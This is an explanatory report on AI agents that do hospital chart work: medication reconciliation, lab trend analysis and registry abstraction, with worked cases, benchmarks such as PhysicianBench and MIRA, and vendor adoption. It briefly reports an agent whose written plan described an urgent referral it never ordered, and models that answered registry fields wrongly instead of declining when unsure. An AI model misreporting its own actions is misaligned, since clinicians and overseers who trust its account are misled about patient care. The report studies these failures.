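# Clinical AI agents for multi-step chart work: medication reconciliation, lab trend analysis and registry abstraction

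## What are the three chart tasks, and what does an AI agent do in them?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient, including notes, orders, test results and medication lists. Much hospital work involves reading this record for a specific purpose. In medication reconciliation, a pharmacist, nurse or physician compares the drugs a patient takes at home with those the hospital has ordered when the patient arrives on a ward. In lab trend analysis, a physician might look back over years of blood results to check for a slow decline in kidney function. In registry abstraction, trained staff answer questions for a national database about every patient who had a certain procedure. Hospitals and software companies are now trying out AI agents on this kind of work. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, receiving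 the result and choosing the next action.

### What a record contains

Part of the record is structured, with each item in a field that has a fixed meaning, such as a date of birth, an allergy, a potassium result with its unit and time, or an order for an antibiotic. A larger part is free text, such as progress notes, operation reports and discharge summaries. The record also includes scanned pages, PDF files, and records from other hospitals and practices, which may arrive in any of these forms. The parts overlap and often conflict. For example, a physician who writes a diagnosis in a note is supposed to enter it in a structured field as well, but busy physicians skip the second entry.

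*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels that uses Epic's record software, gives this material to a language model. The hospital's assistant takes allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations from structured fields, along with the date each was recorded. It also takes up to 20 notes and reports, with a limit of 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words). It fetches the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from the Brussels regional exchange network, and a separate program converts any PDFs to text. For a patient with a long history, these limits exclude most of the chart. Technical faults can exclude more, as in one case where the assistant left out pathology results that were in the record, because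 the hospital's data interface had not indexed them correctly.

That interface follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that software uses to read and write health records. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, calls the standard's basic building block a "resource". Laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes are different types of resource. In principle, any program that can handle these types can work with any hospital's records.

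Records in a common format can still use different names for the same test or drug, so two code systems provide standard identifiers. LOINC, which the Regenstrief Institute maintains, gives each kind of measurement a code. The codes are meant to let hospitals automatically file results from many senders in the right place, according to *LOINC, a universal standard for identifying laboratory observations* (2003). Blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has the code 2160-0.

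RxNorm does the same for drugs in the United States. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* lists five source names for one product, including "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET", that all map to the code 198013. The code specifies an ingredient, a strength and a dose form, but not how often the patient takes the tablet, so two medication lists can have identical codes but different daily doses. RxNorm does not cover dietary supplements, which matters for any task meant to establish everything a patient takes.

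### How the agent loop works

Suppose a physician asks whether a patient's kidney function has changed since she started valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that can affect the kidneys. The model receives the request and a list of tools, with the information each one requires. A tool call is one action the agent takes on an outside system.

The agent has to find out when the drug started, so its first tool call is a search for the patient's medication orders. The FHIR server returns a bundle of data that includes valsartan 80 mg daily, ordered on 3 March 2026. The surrounding software appends this bundle to the conversation so far and runs the model again on the whole of it. The model now issues a second search:

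`GET Observation?patient=4711&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-01-01`

This call retrieves all creatinine results for the patient since 1 January. The server returns three values: 0.9 mg/dL on 10 February, 1.0 on 14 April and 1.3 on 2 September. On the next pass, the model makes no tool call and writes that creatinine was 0.9 before the drug and 1.3 six months after, a rise of about 44%. The software treats a reply without a tool call as the final answer. The whole sequence from request to answer is one run.

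Even in this short run, the agent could give a wrong answer that looks just as good as a right one. If the 3 March order only renewed a prescription from another clinic, the patient was already taking valsartan in February, so that month's value is not a baseline. The agent could miss this because it works only from the results of the searches it chose to run, not from the whole record.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment built on this plan from de-identified Stanford records. Its tasks took an average of 27 tool calls, and the best of 12 models completed them 46% of the time in a single run. The software around the model cuts off any tool response longer than 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search by code or date. It ends a run after 100 steps, or earlier if the same tool returns the same error five times in a row. A hospital that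 set these limits differently would see somewhat different behaviour from an agent using the same model.

One of their published runs, by Claude Opus 4.6, shows the loop on the real chart of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produced too little cortisol. The agent first searched broadly for diagnoses, active medications, laboratory results and vital signs, then searched for single tests by LOINC code. The search for creatinine returned one value. The search for 3016-3, a code for thyroid-stimulating hormone, returned nothing, although the woman took thyroid replacement every day and her physicians would ordinarily monitor that hormone. Perhaps nobody ordered the test, another laboratory ran it, or the result is filed under a related code. The agent can search again by name or look in the notes, but the empty result doesn't force it to.

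### Reading and writing

In the valsartan example, the agent only read the record. In FHIR, a GET request searches the record without changing it, while a POST request creates something new in it. Of the 14 tools that Liu and colleagues provided, nine run searches, four create entries (medication orders, orders for tests and referrals, appointments, and messages), and one saves a text file.

A wrong medication order goes straight into the queue that pharmacists and nurses work from, while a wrong answer to a question does harm only if somebody acts on it. A hospital may therefore give an agent only search tools, or let it write in draft mode, where entries have no effect until a named person approves them.

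Conversely, an agent's text can describe an action that is missing from the record. In the adrenal case, the agent's written plan included an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created the order. A physician who read only the plan would have assumed the referral had been ordered.

### The shape of each task

Medication reconciliation starts from conflicting sources: the patient's account of what she takes, her family doctor's list and the pharmacy's dispensing record. A pharmacist, pharmacy technician, nurse or physician uses these to build the best possible medication history, the most complete list of what the patient actually takes, and compares it with the hospital's orders. Each difference is a discrepancy, and it is unintended if no clinician decided on it.

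Suppose the home list includes metoprolol, which slows the heart, and the admission orders do not. The surgeon may have paused it because the patient's blood pressure was low, or the admitting physician may have overlooked it. The two lists look the same in both cases, and the reason, if anyone wrote it down, is in a note. The task ends with a treatment decision on each drug (continue, stop or change).

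Lab trend analysis follows one quantity over a long time. The treating clinician usually does it, often by scrolling through a results table or opening a graph. An agent has to find every measurement, convert the values to one unit, calculate a change or a slope and then interpret it. Software can do the calculation exactly. Collecting the values is less certain, because older ones may survive only in a letter or in another hospital's system, and a trend line drawn from half the points can look complete. In a complaint about the assistant at Saint-Luc, filed as an omission, one physician noted that the patient's tumour marker had been measured every three months "for a very long time".

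Registry abstraction is the most regimented of the three tasks. A registry is a standardised database of patients with one condition or procedure. Researchers use registries for studies, and hospitals use them to measure quality. Trained abstractors read each chart and answer the registry's questions using its written definitions. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examined two American College of Cardiology registries. The registry for implanted heart-rhythm devices had 168 questions, and the one for cardiac catheterisation and coronary stents had 232. Not every question applies to every patient, but 25 charts in the catheterisation registry still required 4,214 answers, about 169 per chart.

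The questions range from date of birth to the patient's frailty. In a pilot on three charts, a language model identified an average of about 15 documents or data sources that might answer a demographic question, and 89 for a question about medical history and risk factors. It could draw an answer from only 42% of the sources for history and risk factors. Even the time of arrival may differ between the ambulance handoff, the triage note, the nursing intake and the bill. The study comes from Carta Healthcare, a registry abstraction company that employs the first two authors, though the study's description of the manual work does not depend on how well any model performed.

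The tasks compare as follows. The entries describe a typical case and are judgements from the structure of the work, not measurements.

| | Medication reconciliation | Lab trend analysis | Registry abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Patient's account, home list, pharmacy records, letters, current orders | Structured results over years, plus older values in letters and outside records | The whole chart, read against the registry's definitions |
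| Number of steps | Several per drug, repeated for each source | A few searches, then a calculation and an interpretation | A hundred or more questions per chart, over many charts |
| Is the record changed? | Yes, once someone acts on the decisions: orders start, stop or change | Usually not; the product is a summary or an answer | The patient's chart is not; a separate registry record is created |
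| How soon can an error reach a patient? | Within hours, at the next dose | At the next decision that relies on the trend | Rarely directly; months or years later, through quality measures and research |
| Who would notice it? | The pharmacist or nurse who handles the order, or the patient | A clinician who opens the underlying results | A second abstractor or an auditor, if one checks that chart |

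Medication errors do harm fastest, but several people handle a drug before the patient swallows it, and the patient may notice that a tablet is wrong. A registry error does no immediate harm, but almost no one sees it, and an agent that misreads a definition will repeat the mistake in every chart in the batch. At 169 answers per chart, a batch of 100 charts contains nearly 17,000 answers, so an error rate of only 1% would leave about 170 wrong.

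### How to score an agent's answers

Scoring an agent requires a reference answer. In the registry study, two certified abstractors answered every question independently and then discussed the ones on which they differed. If one had taken an arrival time of 14:05 from the triage note and the other 14:20 from the nursing intake, they would have gone back to the registry's definition and settled on one. The agent is scored against this consensus answer, which can still be wrong because both abstractors can be wrong. They agreed on about 98% of questions before any discussion, though the many easy questions raise that figure.

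Many tasks have no fixed list of questions, so the agent must decide how many items to report. Two numbers then describe its performance. Suppose a patient's chart contains 8 real discrepancies between the home medication list and the orders, and the agent reports 10, of which 6 are real.

- Precision is the share of reported items that are right: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of true items that the agent reported: 6 out of 8, or 75%.

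The pharmacist who reviews this output has to spend time dismissing four false alarms, but the two missed discrepancies never appear on her screen. An agent can always raise its recall by reporting more, down to every trivial difference in spelling, but its precision will fall. High precision or high recall therefore means little without the other figure.

Matheson and colleagues found that on registry questions where the models' accuracy was below 80%, recall remained above 90% while precision fell below 60%. The models were instructed to decline when unsure but seldom did, so they filled in most of the hard fields, often wrongly.

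### How far hospitals had come by late 2026

The AI that has spread fastest in hospitals listens to the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the note. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic's software had adopted such a tool, according to a study in the *American Journal of Managed Care* summarised in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Writing up a single visit is a much narrower task than working through years of a patient's chart.

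Assistants that read the chart came next, and Saint-Luc has published unusually full figures on one. After a pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened its assistant, which runs the language model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own servers, to all physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and just over half of them used it at least weekly. Users asked for a specific piece of information in 36.8% of conversations and for a summary in 26.5%. Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure time saved or patient outcomes. The figures show that clinicians wanted the tool, but they don't establish its error rate, because users rated fewer than 1% of its replies. The assistant is only partly an agent, since fixed rules select most of the patient data before the model begins to answer.

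In the United States, the large record vendors build such functions into their own products. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reported that by February 2026 at least seven organisations were using Epic's note-drafting tool, and that Epic was also offering clinicians chart summaries. An Epic vice president described a future tool that would pull up a patient's blood-pressure graph and look at the trend during a visit. At the HIMSS health-technology conference that year, Epic said more than 85% of its customers were using its AI "in some capacity" (TechTarget, *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*). That figure also covers billing and patient messages. Epic also presented Agent Factory there, a platform on which hospitals can build their own agents.

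In August, both of the big vendors introduced chart review tools. Oracle Health added a function that summarises history, laboratory results and medications from across the record, though clinicians must still review, edit and sign the documentation, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. Epic announced Ergo Visit, which gathers information from the record before and during an appointment. Ergo Visit started small. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, named Ochsner Health in Louisiana as the first to go live, and TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) adds five physicians in an Epic collaborative. By early September, ChatGPT for Healthcare also had an Epic integration, Bruce (2026) reported in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*.

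Health systems seem to make little use so far of agents that act on clinical matters without a person's approval. In a Becker's Hospital Review article that was online by February 2026, executives described agents that mostly do administrative work. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months. HonorHealth in Arizona had moved somewhat closer to clinical work, with agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, but only in those departments. Jane Moran, Mass General Brigham's chief information officer, said "we haven't broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents yet".

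Diaz (2026) reported in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* on 20 October that Epic was looking at agents for routine care. A day later, Landi (2026) described in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* a new function that lets Epic's agents retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' software. Agents are therefore quickly gaining the technical means to act across a hospital's systems. But a product launch is poor evidence of use on the wards, and the executives' earlier description of autonomous clinical agents as rare remains the best available, though it is now somewhat dated.

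## How accurately can an agent build and compare medication lists?

Physicians who compile the best possible medication history on their own tend to miss many medications. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, Kovačević, Nedinić and colleagues (2025) compared two medication lists for each of 65 patients at a university hospital in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, in spring 2023. The admitting physicians had recorded 189 medications, while clinical pharmacists, who made their own lists within 24 hours of admission, recorded 334.

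The pharmacists used more sources than the physicians, who relied mainly on a conversation with the patient and, before planned operations, on the anaesthetist's report. The pharmacists also read the family doctor's records and older documents, spoke to relatives and looked at the medicines patients had brought with them. Their questionnaire covered over-the-counter drugs, herbal products and supplements.

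They then asked the physicians whether each difference was deliberate. Of 155 discrepancies, 112 were unintended, including 102 drugs the physician had left out, five wrong doses and three wrong intervals. The other 43 were justified decisions that nobody had written down. The 102 omissions and 43 deliberate differences add up to 145, exactly the gap between the two lists, which suggests that physicians left out almost a third of the missing drugs on purpose. If so, a program that only compared the lists would have reported all 145 as errors. The study had no third list to check the pharmacists against, so their count of 334 is the best available but may still be too low.

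### From three lists to one

This invented case illustrates the agent's task. A 74-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis and a coronary stent is admitted to hospital with pneumonia on 5 October. The agent has a discharge letter from January, the pharmacy's dispensing record and the patient's own account. A physician has already written the admission orders.

| Drug | Discharge letter, January | Pharmacy record, last fill | Patient's account | Admission orders |
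|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate (arthritis) | 15 mg once weekly | 24 tablets of 2.5 mg, "as directed", 20 September | Six small tablets every Monday | 15 mg once daily |
| Lisinopril (blood pressure) | 20 mg daily | Lisinopril-hydrochlorothiazide 20/12.5 mg daily, 20 September | One blood-pressure tablet a day | Lisinopril 20 mg daily |
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) | 40 mg daily | 40 mg daily, 20 September | "Lipitor" | 40 mg daily |
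| Clopidogrel (prevents clots) | 75 mg daily until 30 June | 75 mg daily, 2 June | Stopped in the summer | 75 mg daily |
| Amlodipine (blood pressure) | 5 mg daily | 5 mg daily, 20 September, automatic refill | Stopped in August because her ankles swelled | None |
| Ibuprofen (pain) | None | None | 400 mg most days, from a supermarket | None |

The first step is to collect the sources, and the typical error at this step is overlooking an over-the-counter drug. Neither document lists the ibuprofen, so even an agent that reads both perfectly will miss it unless somebody asks the patient about medicines she buys herself.

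Next, the agent extracts the drug, dose, route and frequency from each entry. Prescription instructions are often untidy. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, imported instructions used to arrive as free text with missing parts and inconsistent wording, such as "by mouth" in one entry and "orally" in another, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI improves medication management and aids caregivers at Emory Healthcare*. The pharmacy's entry for methotrexate has no frequency. Most tablets are taken daily, so a model that fills the gap with the usual value will write "daily" instead of the intended "weekly". That would be seven times the intended dose of a drug that can shut down the bone marrow. The agent can check the frequency against the quantity, since 24 tablets last four weeks at six a week but only four days at six a day.

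The agent then maps brand and generic names to common codes. Lipitor is a brand of atorvastatin, so those entries are the same drug. The combination tablet is harder because RxNorm gives it its own code. An agent that compares product codes will report two differences, a missing combination tablet and an extra lisinopril. If it matches only on the first ingredient, it will report none. To get the right answer, it has to split the tablet into lisinopril 20 mg, which the physician ordered, and hydrochlorothiazide 12.5 mg, which the physician didn't. If it attaches the strengths to the wrong ingredients, it will report two dose errors that don't exist.

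Next, the agent should merge duplicate entries. A dispensing record usually has one line per refill, so atorvastatin may appear nine times since January when the list needs only one entry. The agent must not merge a 5 mg and a 2 mg warfarin tablet that a patient takes together to make up 7 mg.

While merging, the agent also has to decide whether the patient still takes each drug. The documents settle this for clopidogrel, because the letter gives an end date and the fills stop in June. An agent that ignores the end date will wrongly keep the drug on the list. For amlodipine, the letter and the regular refills both suggest that she still takes it, but she stopped taking the tablets even though the pharmacy kept dispensing them.

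Some record software already includes tools meant to automate this judgement. Elation Health's *Reconciling active medications*, a help page for its customers, describes an AI function that flags drugs a patient is "likely not taking". The function uses prescription duration, fill patterns, the problem list and the patient's age. A clinician can then discontinue several drugs at once. The function would probably flag the clopidogrel from those inputs, but it is unlikely to flag the amlodipine, because that prescription is refilled regularly.

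The finished history contains methotrexate 15 mg weekly, lisinopril-hydrochlorothiazide 20/12.5 mg daily, atorvastatin 40 mg daily and ibuprofen 400 mg most days. Comparing it with the orders shows four discrepancies.

| Drug | At home | Ordered | Discrepancy | How an agent could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate | 15 mg weekly | 15 mg daily | Wrong frequency | It compares only names and doses |
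| Hydrochlorothiazide | 12.5 mg daily, in the combination tablet | None | Omission | It matches the tablet to plain lisinopril |
| Clopidogrel | Stopped in June | 75 mg daily | Order for a stopped drug | It treats the January letter as current |
| Ibuprofen | 400 mg most days | None | Omission, possibly deliberate | Nobody asks the patient |

An agent might read only the two documents, count every fill as use, ignore end dates and match combination tablets on their first ingredient. It would then correctly report the methotrexate discrepancy but wrongly report amlodipine as missing. One of its two reports would be right (50% precision), and it would have found one of the four real discrepancies (25% recall), even though it extracted every drug name in its sources correctly. Accurate extraction therefore doesn't guarantee a useful reconciliation.

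The table doesn't show which of the four could harm her most. That is a separate judgement, related to the one that *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested. The table also doesn't show what to do about the four, which Corti's product description, *Medication Reconciliation Agent*, leaves to people. The agent lists omissions, duplications and conflicting doses, and clinicians validate the result before anyone finalises the orders.

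### Most research stops at the first step

Researchers have worked on automating parts of medication reconciliation for more than 20 years, but mostly on building the medication history. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies published up to June 2024 and divided the work into building the history, identifying discrepancies and resolving them. All 94 addressed some part of building the history, two also identified discrepancies, and none resolved them.

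Even the studies of medication history focused mostly on extraction. Of the 72 studies that used free text, 57 extracted details such as dose and frequency, but only 28 linked those details to a particular drug. Nine tried to detect that someone had stopped a drug or changed its dose, the information needed for the clopidogrel above. Another 21 studies worked from images, mostly to identify pills from photographs.

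Two of the review's 94 studies compared medication lists. One extracted drugs from clinical notes, matched them to the discharge prescriptions and labelled each one "matched" or "discrepant". The other built a web application in which patients confirmed or corrected a list from their record. Only one of the 94 studies tested whether people could use the tool, and 61 relied on public benchmark data. The review is useful for understanding the older research, but its literature search ended before most current agents existed, so it is a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do.

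The missing last step, acting on the list, appears to matter a great deal. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People*, a retrospective study, compared three ways of organising admissions. Under usual care, obtaining a medication history took a median of 26.7 hours, and 70.6% of patients had at least one medication error. When pharmacists took the history early, the wait fell to 2.6 hours and the share of patients with an error fell to 50.8%. When pharmacists also helped write the orders, that share fell to 5.8%. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the larger reduction in errors came when the person with the accurate list could also act on it. An agent that only delivers a list faster might achieve no more than the smaller reduction.

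### The layout of the data changes the answer

Structured records should be easier to work from than notes, because every entry has a drug name, a code and a status such as "active" or "completed". *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested whether language models can list the active drugs from such records, and whether the layout of the data affects how well they do it. The test used 200 synthetic patients generated with Synthea, an open-source simulator. Each had at least ten years of medication history and 1 to 16 active drugs (median five).

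Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received every record in four layouts. The first was raw JSON, the nested format computers use to exchange FHIR data. The second was a table with one row per prescription, in date order. The third was a narrative with a plain sentence for each drug, which put active drugs first under their own heading. The fourth was a timeline with one short line per prescription, from oldest to newest. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when both are high.

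| Model (billions of parameters) | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B (7) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| BioMistral-7B (7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (70) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Switching from JSON to the narrative raised Mistral-7B's score by 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B's score slightly. It made no statistically significant difference for the smallest or the largest model. BioMistral, a model further trained on medical papers, returned garbled text or repeated its instructions.

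The narrative did better partly because the program that prepared it had already sorted the drugs by status. The drugs the models had to identify were listed under the heading "Currently active medications". A hospital could have that program print the active entries without using a language model. The experiment is therefore most useful as a test of how well models copy a long list.

The smaller models omitted more drugs as medication lists grew longer. Mistral-7B listed 96% of the active drugs for patients who took one, but 24% for patients who took 11. Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 80% for patients who took ten or more, while the 70-billion-parameter model listed nearly all the drugs for patients who took up to 16. The length of the patient's history had no effect. Pator concludes that the difficulty is writing out many drugs in a single answer, and reconciliation matters most for patients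 with the longest lists.

In his results, precision exceeded recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and layout, although he reports that it did in all 20. The two were equal in the other five, and in four of those BioMistral scored zero on both. Overall, the models still left out real drugs more often than they invented false ones, and omissions are the errors a reviewer is least likely to see.

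The largest model probably scored poorly on the timeline because the scoring required an exact match of the drug's name. Pator suggests that the model struggled to reason about time, but most of its wrong entries there were correct drugs with the RxNorm code added. On the other hand, synthetic records lack the misspellings, blank fields and outdated statuses of real ones. The amlodipine in the invented case would have the status "active", so even a model with a perfect score on this test would put it on the list.

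### MIRA and the simulated patient

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) had a harder task because it had to ask for the medication list. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA on OpenAI's GPT-4o and placed it in a simulated emergency department (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, *Nature*, June 2026). It interviews patients, orders tests, makes diagnoses, prescribes drugs and admits patients to the hospital. The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a US academic medical centre, and covered eight diagnoses, most commonly appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation.

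A second language model played the patient. Only that model had the home medication list from the real record, so MIRA had to obtain it through conversation. MIRA then entered each drug in structured form and, where applicable, whether to continue or pause it. Of the 574 patients, 156 took no medication, and the longest list had 34 drugs. Ten physicians, four board-certified and six of mixed experience, worked under the same conditions on a subset of 311 cases. The results come from the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

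| | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed-experience physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, drug names | 95.2% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Precision, drug names | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Therapeutic duplication | 4.62% | 6.81% | 0.72% |

MIRA's recall has a 95% confidence interval of 92.6% to 97.4%. Its entries matched the reference on dose for 95.6% of drugs, on timing for 92.6%, on frequency for 92.8% and on route for 96.4%. The complete prescription matched for 88.0%, so a list of ten drugs would have about one entry that differs from the reference. If the four kinds of error were independent, only about 79% of prescriptions would match in full, so MIRA's errors seem to cluster in the same entries.

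Some of those differences are harmless. The reference often lacked a dose or a frequency, so MIRA had to propose one, and the scoring counted it as a mismatch. But the supplement prints MIRA's full output for one patient, and a few of its 31 entries contradict themselves. One entry's text reads "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", a total of 14 mg, but its structured fields contain 6 mg once a day. A nurse who read the text would give the right amount, but pharmacy software that calculated from the fields would use less than half of it. Another entry lists a laxative "as needed" in the text but as a daily drug in the fields.

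Therapeutic duplication means a patient has two orders for the same or an equivalent treatment. MIRA once prescribed the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice. In another case, it started warfarin and enoxaparin together for a clot in the lung, which is standard treatment, but failed to note that the enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. A duplication rate of 4.62% can therefore include both acceptable overlaps and errors. Ferber and colleagues suggest adding a fixed rule to the ordering software that blocks repeated orders, which would have blocked the second ondansetron order.

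The physicians' low recall is a poor measure of their ability. In Banja Luka, physicians on ordinary wards recorded up to 57% of the drugs that pharmacists found. In the simulation, many entered only part of the list or wrote an instruction such as "continue home medications", and they received credit for the instruction. Ferber and colleagues attribute the gap to the way emergency departments divide the work. They cite one study in which a full history took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency physicians spent about two minutes per hour on reconciliation.

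MIRA's own score has an equally important limit, because the simulated patient held the reference list and a complete interview was enough to reproduce it. There was no pharmacy record to contradict the patient and no tablet that she had stopped taking without saying so, so most of the steps in the worked example never came up. Ferber and colleagues describe the evaluation as a test of "structured documentation completeness" and do not claim that it proves an AI is better than clinicians at the task. They propose that an agent could draft the list for a clinician to approve.

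### What the referees objected to

The peer review file published by *Nature* shows how much the medication results changed before publication. In the first version, MIRA's recall was 94.6% and the physicians' was 5.1%, because the scoring gave no credit for "continue home meds". One referee wrote that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence", since MIRA's instructions told it to list every drug. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had asked the physicians to prescribe the relevant medications too, but accepted that the shorthand is normal in emergency care. After they credited it as a full match and recruited the four board-certified physicians, the gap was still very large.

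The same referee asked for precision as well as recall. Ferber and colleagues at first resisted, arguing that MIRA also had to start new treatment and that a simple precision score would count a necessary antibiotic as an error. The referee raised the point again in the next round, noting that Ferber and colleagues had themselves reported duplicate prescriptions. The final paper reports precision but excludes new drugs that the patient's condition required. This is reasonable, but it means the 99.6% applies only to the home medication list and does not show whether MIRA prescribed too much overall.

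Another referee objected that the task was information extraction from a language model, since the simulated patient was built from a tidy summary written after the hospital stay and was in effect a "perfect historian". Ferber and colleagues answered that the work was "far from trivial", because MIRA had to draw out the drug history in conversation, reconcile synonyms and doses, and produce valid orders while also working on a diagnosis. They later tested whether the simulated patient answered rephrased questions consistently and whether it leaked the diagnosis. The referee accepted these tests but thought that only a prospective trial could remove the limitation. That seems right, because consistent answers make the simulated patient a better test instrument but do not show how an agent copes with real patients, who forget.

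MIMIC-IV is public, so GPT-4o may have seen these records during training. A referee warned that the results might therefore be an upper bound, and the final version of the paper acknowledges this possibility. The model's age could bias the results the other way, since The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* noted that MIRA's base model was already outdated when the paper appeared. A newer model might well make fewer errors in the structured fields, but it would still be tested with a patient who has perfect memory.

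### What a spoken interview adds

In the invented case, only the patient's account showed that she was taking ibuprofen and had stopped amlodipine. An agent can get such information only by talking to her or someone who knows her. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes AMREC, a system that holds such conversations by voice. A modified version of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Pator's experiment, first extracts 18 elements from each prescription on an existing list. The voice agent then goes through the list with the patient, one drug at a time, and corrects whatever doesn't match. Finally, it asks about any other medications and collects the missing details.

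The drug-by-drug questions could reveal the unused amlodipine, and the open question at the end gives the patient a chance to mention the ibuprofen. Handling one prescription at a time may also avoid the omissions that Pator saw when an unmodified version of the same model had to list many drugs in one answer.

AMREC's extraction model extracted 98.3% of prescription elements correctly. Each prescription has 18 elements, so if errors were independent, about 73% of prescriptions would be entirely correct. The true share is probably higher if errors cluster as MIRA's did. In user testing, the voice agent could confirm, correct, remove and add drugs, but this does not show how often the final list matches what a patient takes at home.

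Many of the patients who most need a good medication history cannot give one because they are confused, sedated or do not speak the staff's language. *Optimizing long-acting injectable antipsychotic safety and care continuity through documentation best practices*, a guide for psychiatric services, recommends a standard script for questioning relatives and other informants, with interpreters where necessary. If staff still cannot get an adequate history, it advises them to state this clearly in the record and complete the reconciliation within 24 hours of admission. An agent would also need a way to mark a list as incomplete, since a short list could result from either a failed interview or a patient taking few drugs.

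## Can an agent tell which medication discrepancies matter?

After two medication lists are compared, a clinician must still judge whether each difference was intended, whether it could harm the patient, whether the patient should continue the drug, pause it, change the dose or stop, and who has the knowledge or authority to decide. For the invented patient whose weekly methotrexate became a daily order, any pharmacist could make these judgements at once. Her missing ibuprofen is harder to judge because the physician may have left it out on purpose.

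### Answers that the record may not hold

The next two cases are also invented. A 71-year-old man takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots), because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. A surgeon replaces his hip on 5 October. His preoperative clinic note reads "hold apixaban 48 hours before surgery", and nobody has written down when to restart it. Three days after the operation, an agent compares his home medication list with the ward's orders and finds no apixaban in the orders.

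Someone clearly paused the drug on purpose, but the record doesn't show whether anyone still wants it paused. Restarting it too early could cause bleeding around the new joint, and every further day without it leaves him at risk of a stroke. The agent can check whether he is receiving another anticoagulant in the meantime. The surgeon needs to say that day how well the wound has stopped bleeding.

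Better reading of the notes would not help here, because nobody wrote down a restart date for the apixaban. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to turn home medication lists from hospital discharge summaries into tables, including whether each drug was on hold. Physicians who checked a sample against the source text judged 99.3% of the extracted medication items correct. A model can therefore find most of what such a list contains.

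In the other case, a 66-year-old woman with heart failure takes bisoprolol, which slows the heart. In August a cardiologist at another hospital lowered her dose from 10 mg a day to 5 mg after she fainted with a slow pulse, but the letter never reached her family doctor, whose list still shows 10 mg. The admitting physician copies that dose into the order, so an agent that compares the list with the order finds no discrepancy. If the patient mentions that she takes half a tablet, the agent can report a conflict, but it could easily conclude that she is skipping part of her dose when in fact her cardiologist lowered it. A phone call to the cardiologist's clinic can settle the question.

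Gaps like these occur in real records. In one case from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her family practice's record, and the language model recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live without insulin, so she must already have been taking it. The reviewing clinician concluded that a hospital supplied it, probably through a pump.

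### How many discrepancies could do harm

Researchers still often cite a Toronto study, *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission* (Cornish, Knowles and colleagues, 2005), for the background rate of such discrepancies. The study's researchers screened 523 admissions to general medicine over three months in 2003 and enrolled 151 patients who took at least four regular prescription drugs. A pharmacist or trained student interviewed each patient or a carer and checked the answers against medicine containers, a pharmacy or a written list. The researchers then asked the medical team whether each difference from the admission orders was intended. They gave the hospital 48 hours to correct its orders in the normal way, so their count excludes mistakes that staff caught quickly.

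Of the 151 patients, 81 (53.6%) had at least one unintended discrepancy. Three physicians rated the possible harm from each of the 140 discrepancies.

| Type of discrepancy | Number | Harm unlikely | Possible moderate harm | Possible severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug left out | 65 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong dose | 35 | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong frequency | 24 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong drug | 16 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
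| All | 140 | 86 | 46 | 8 |

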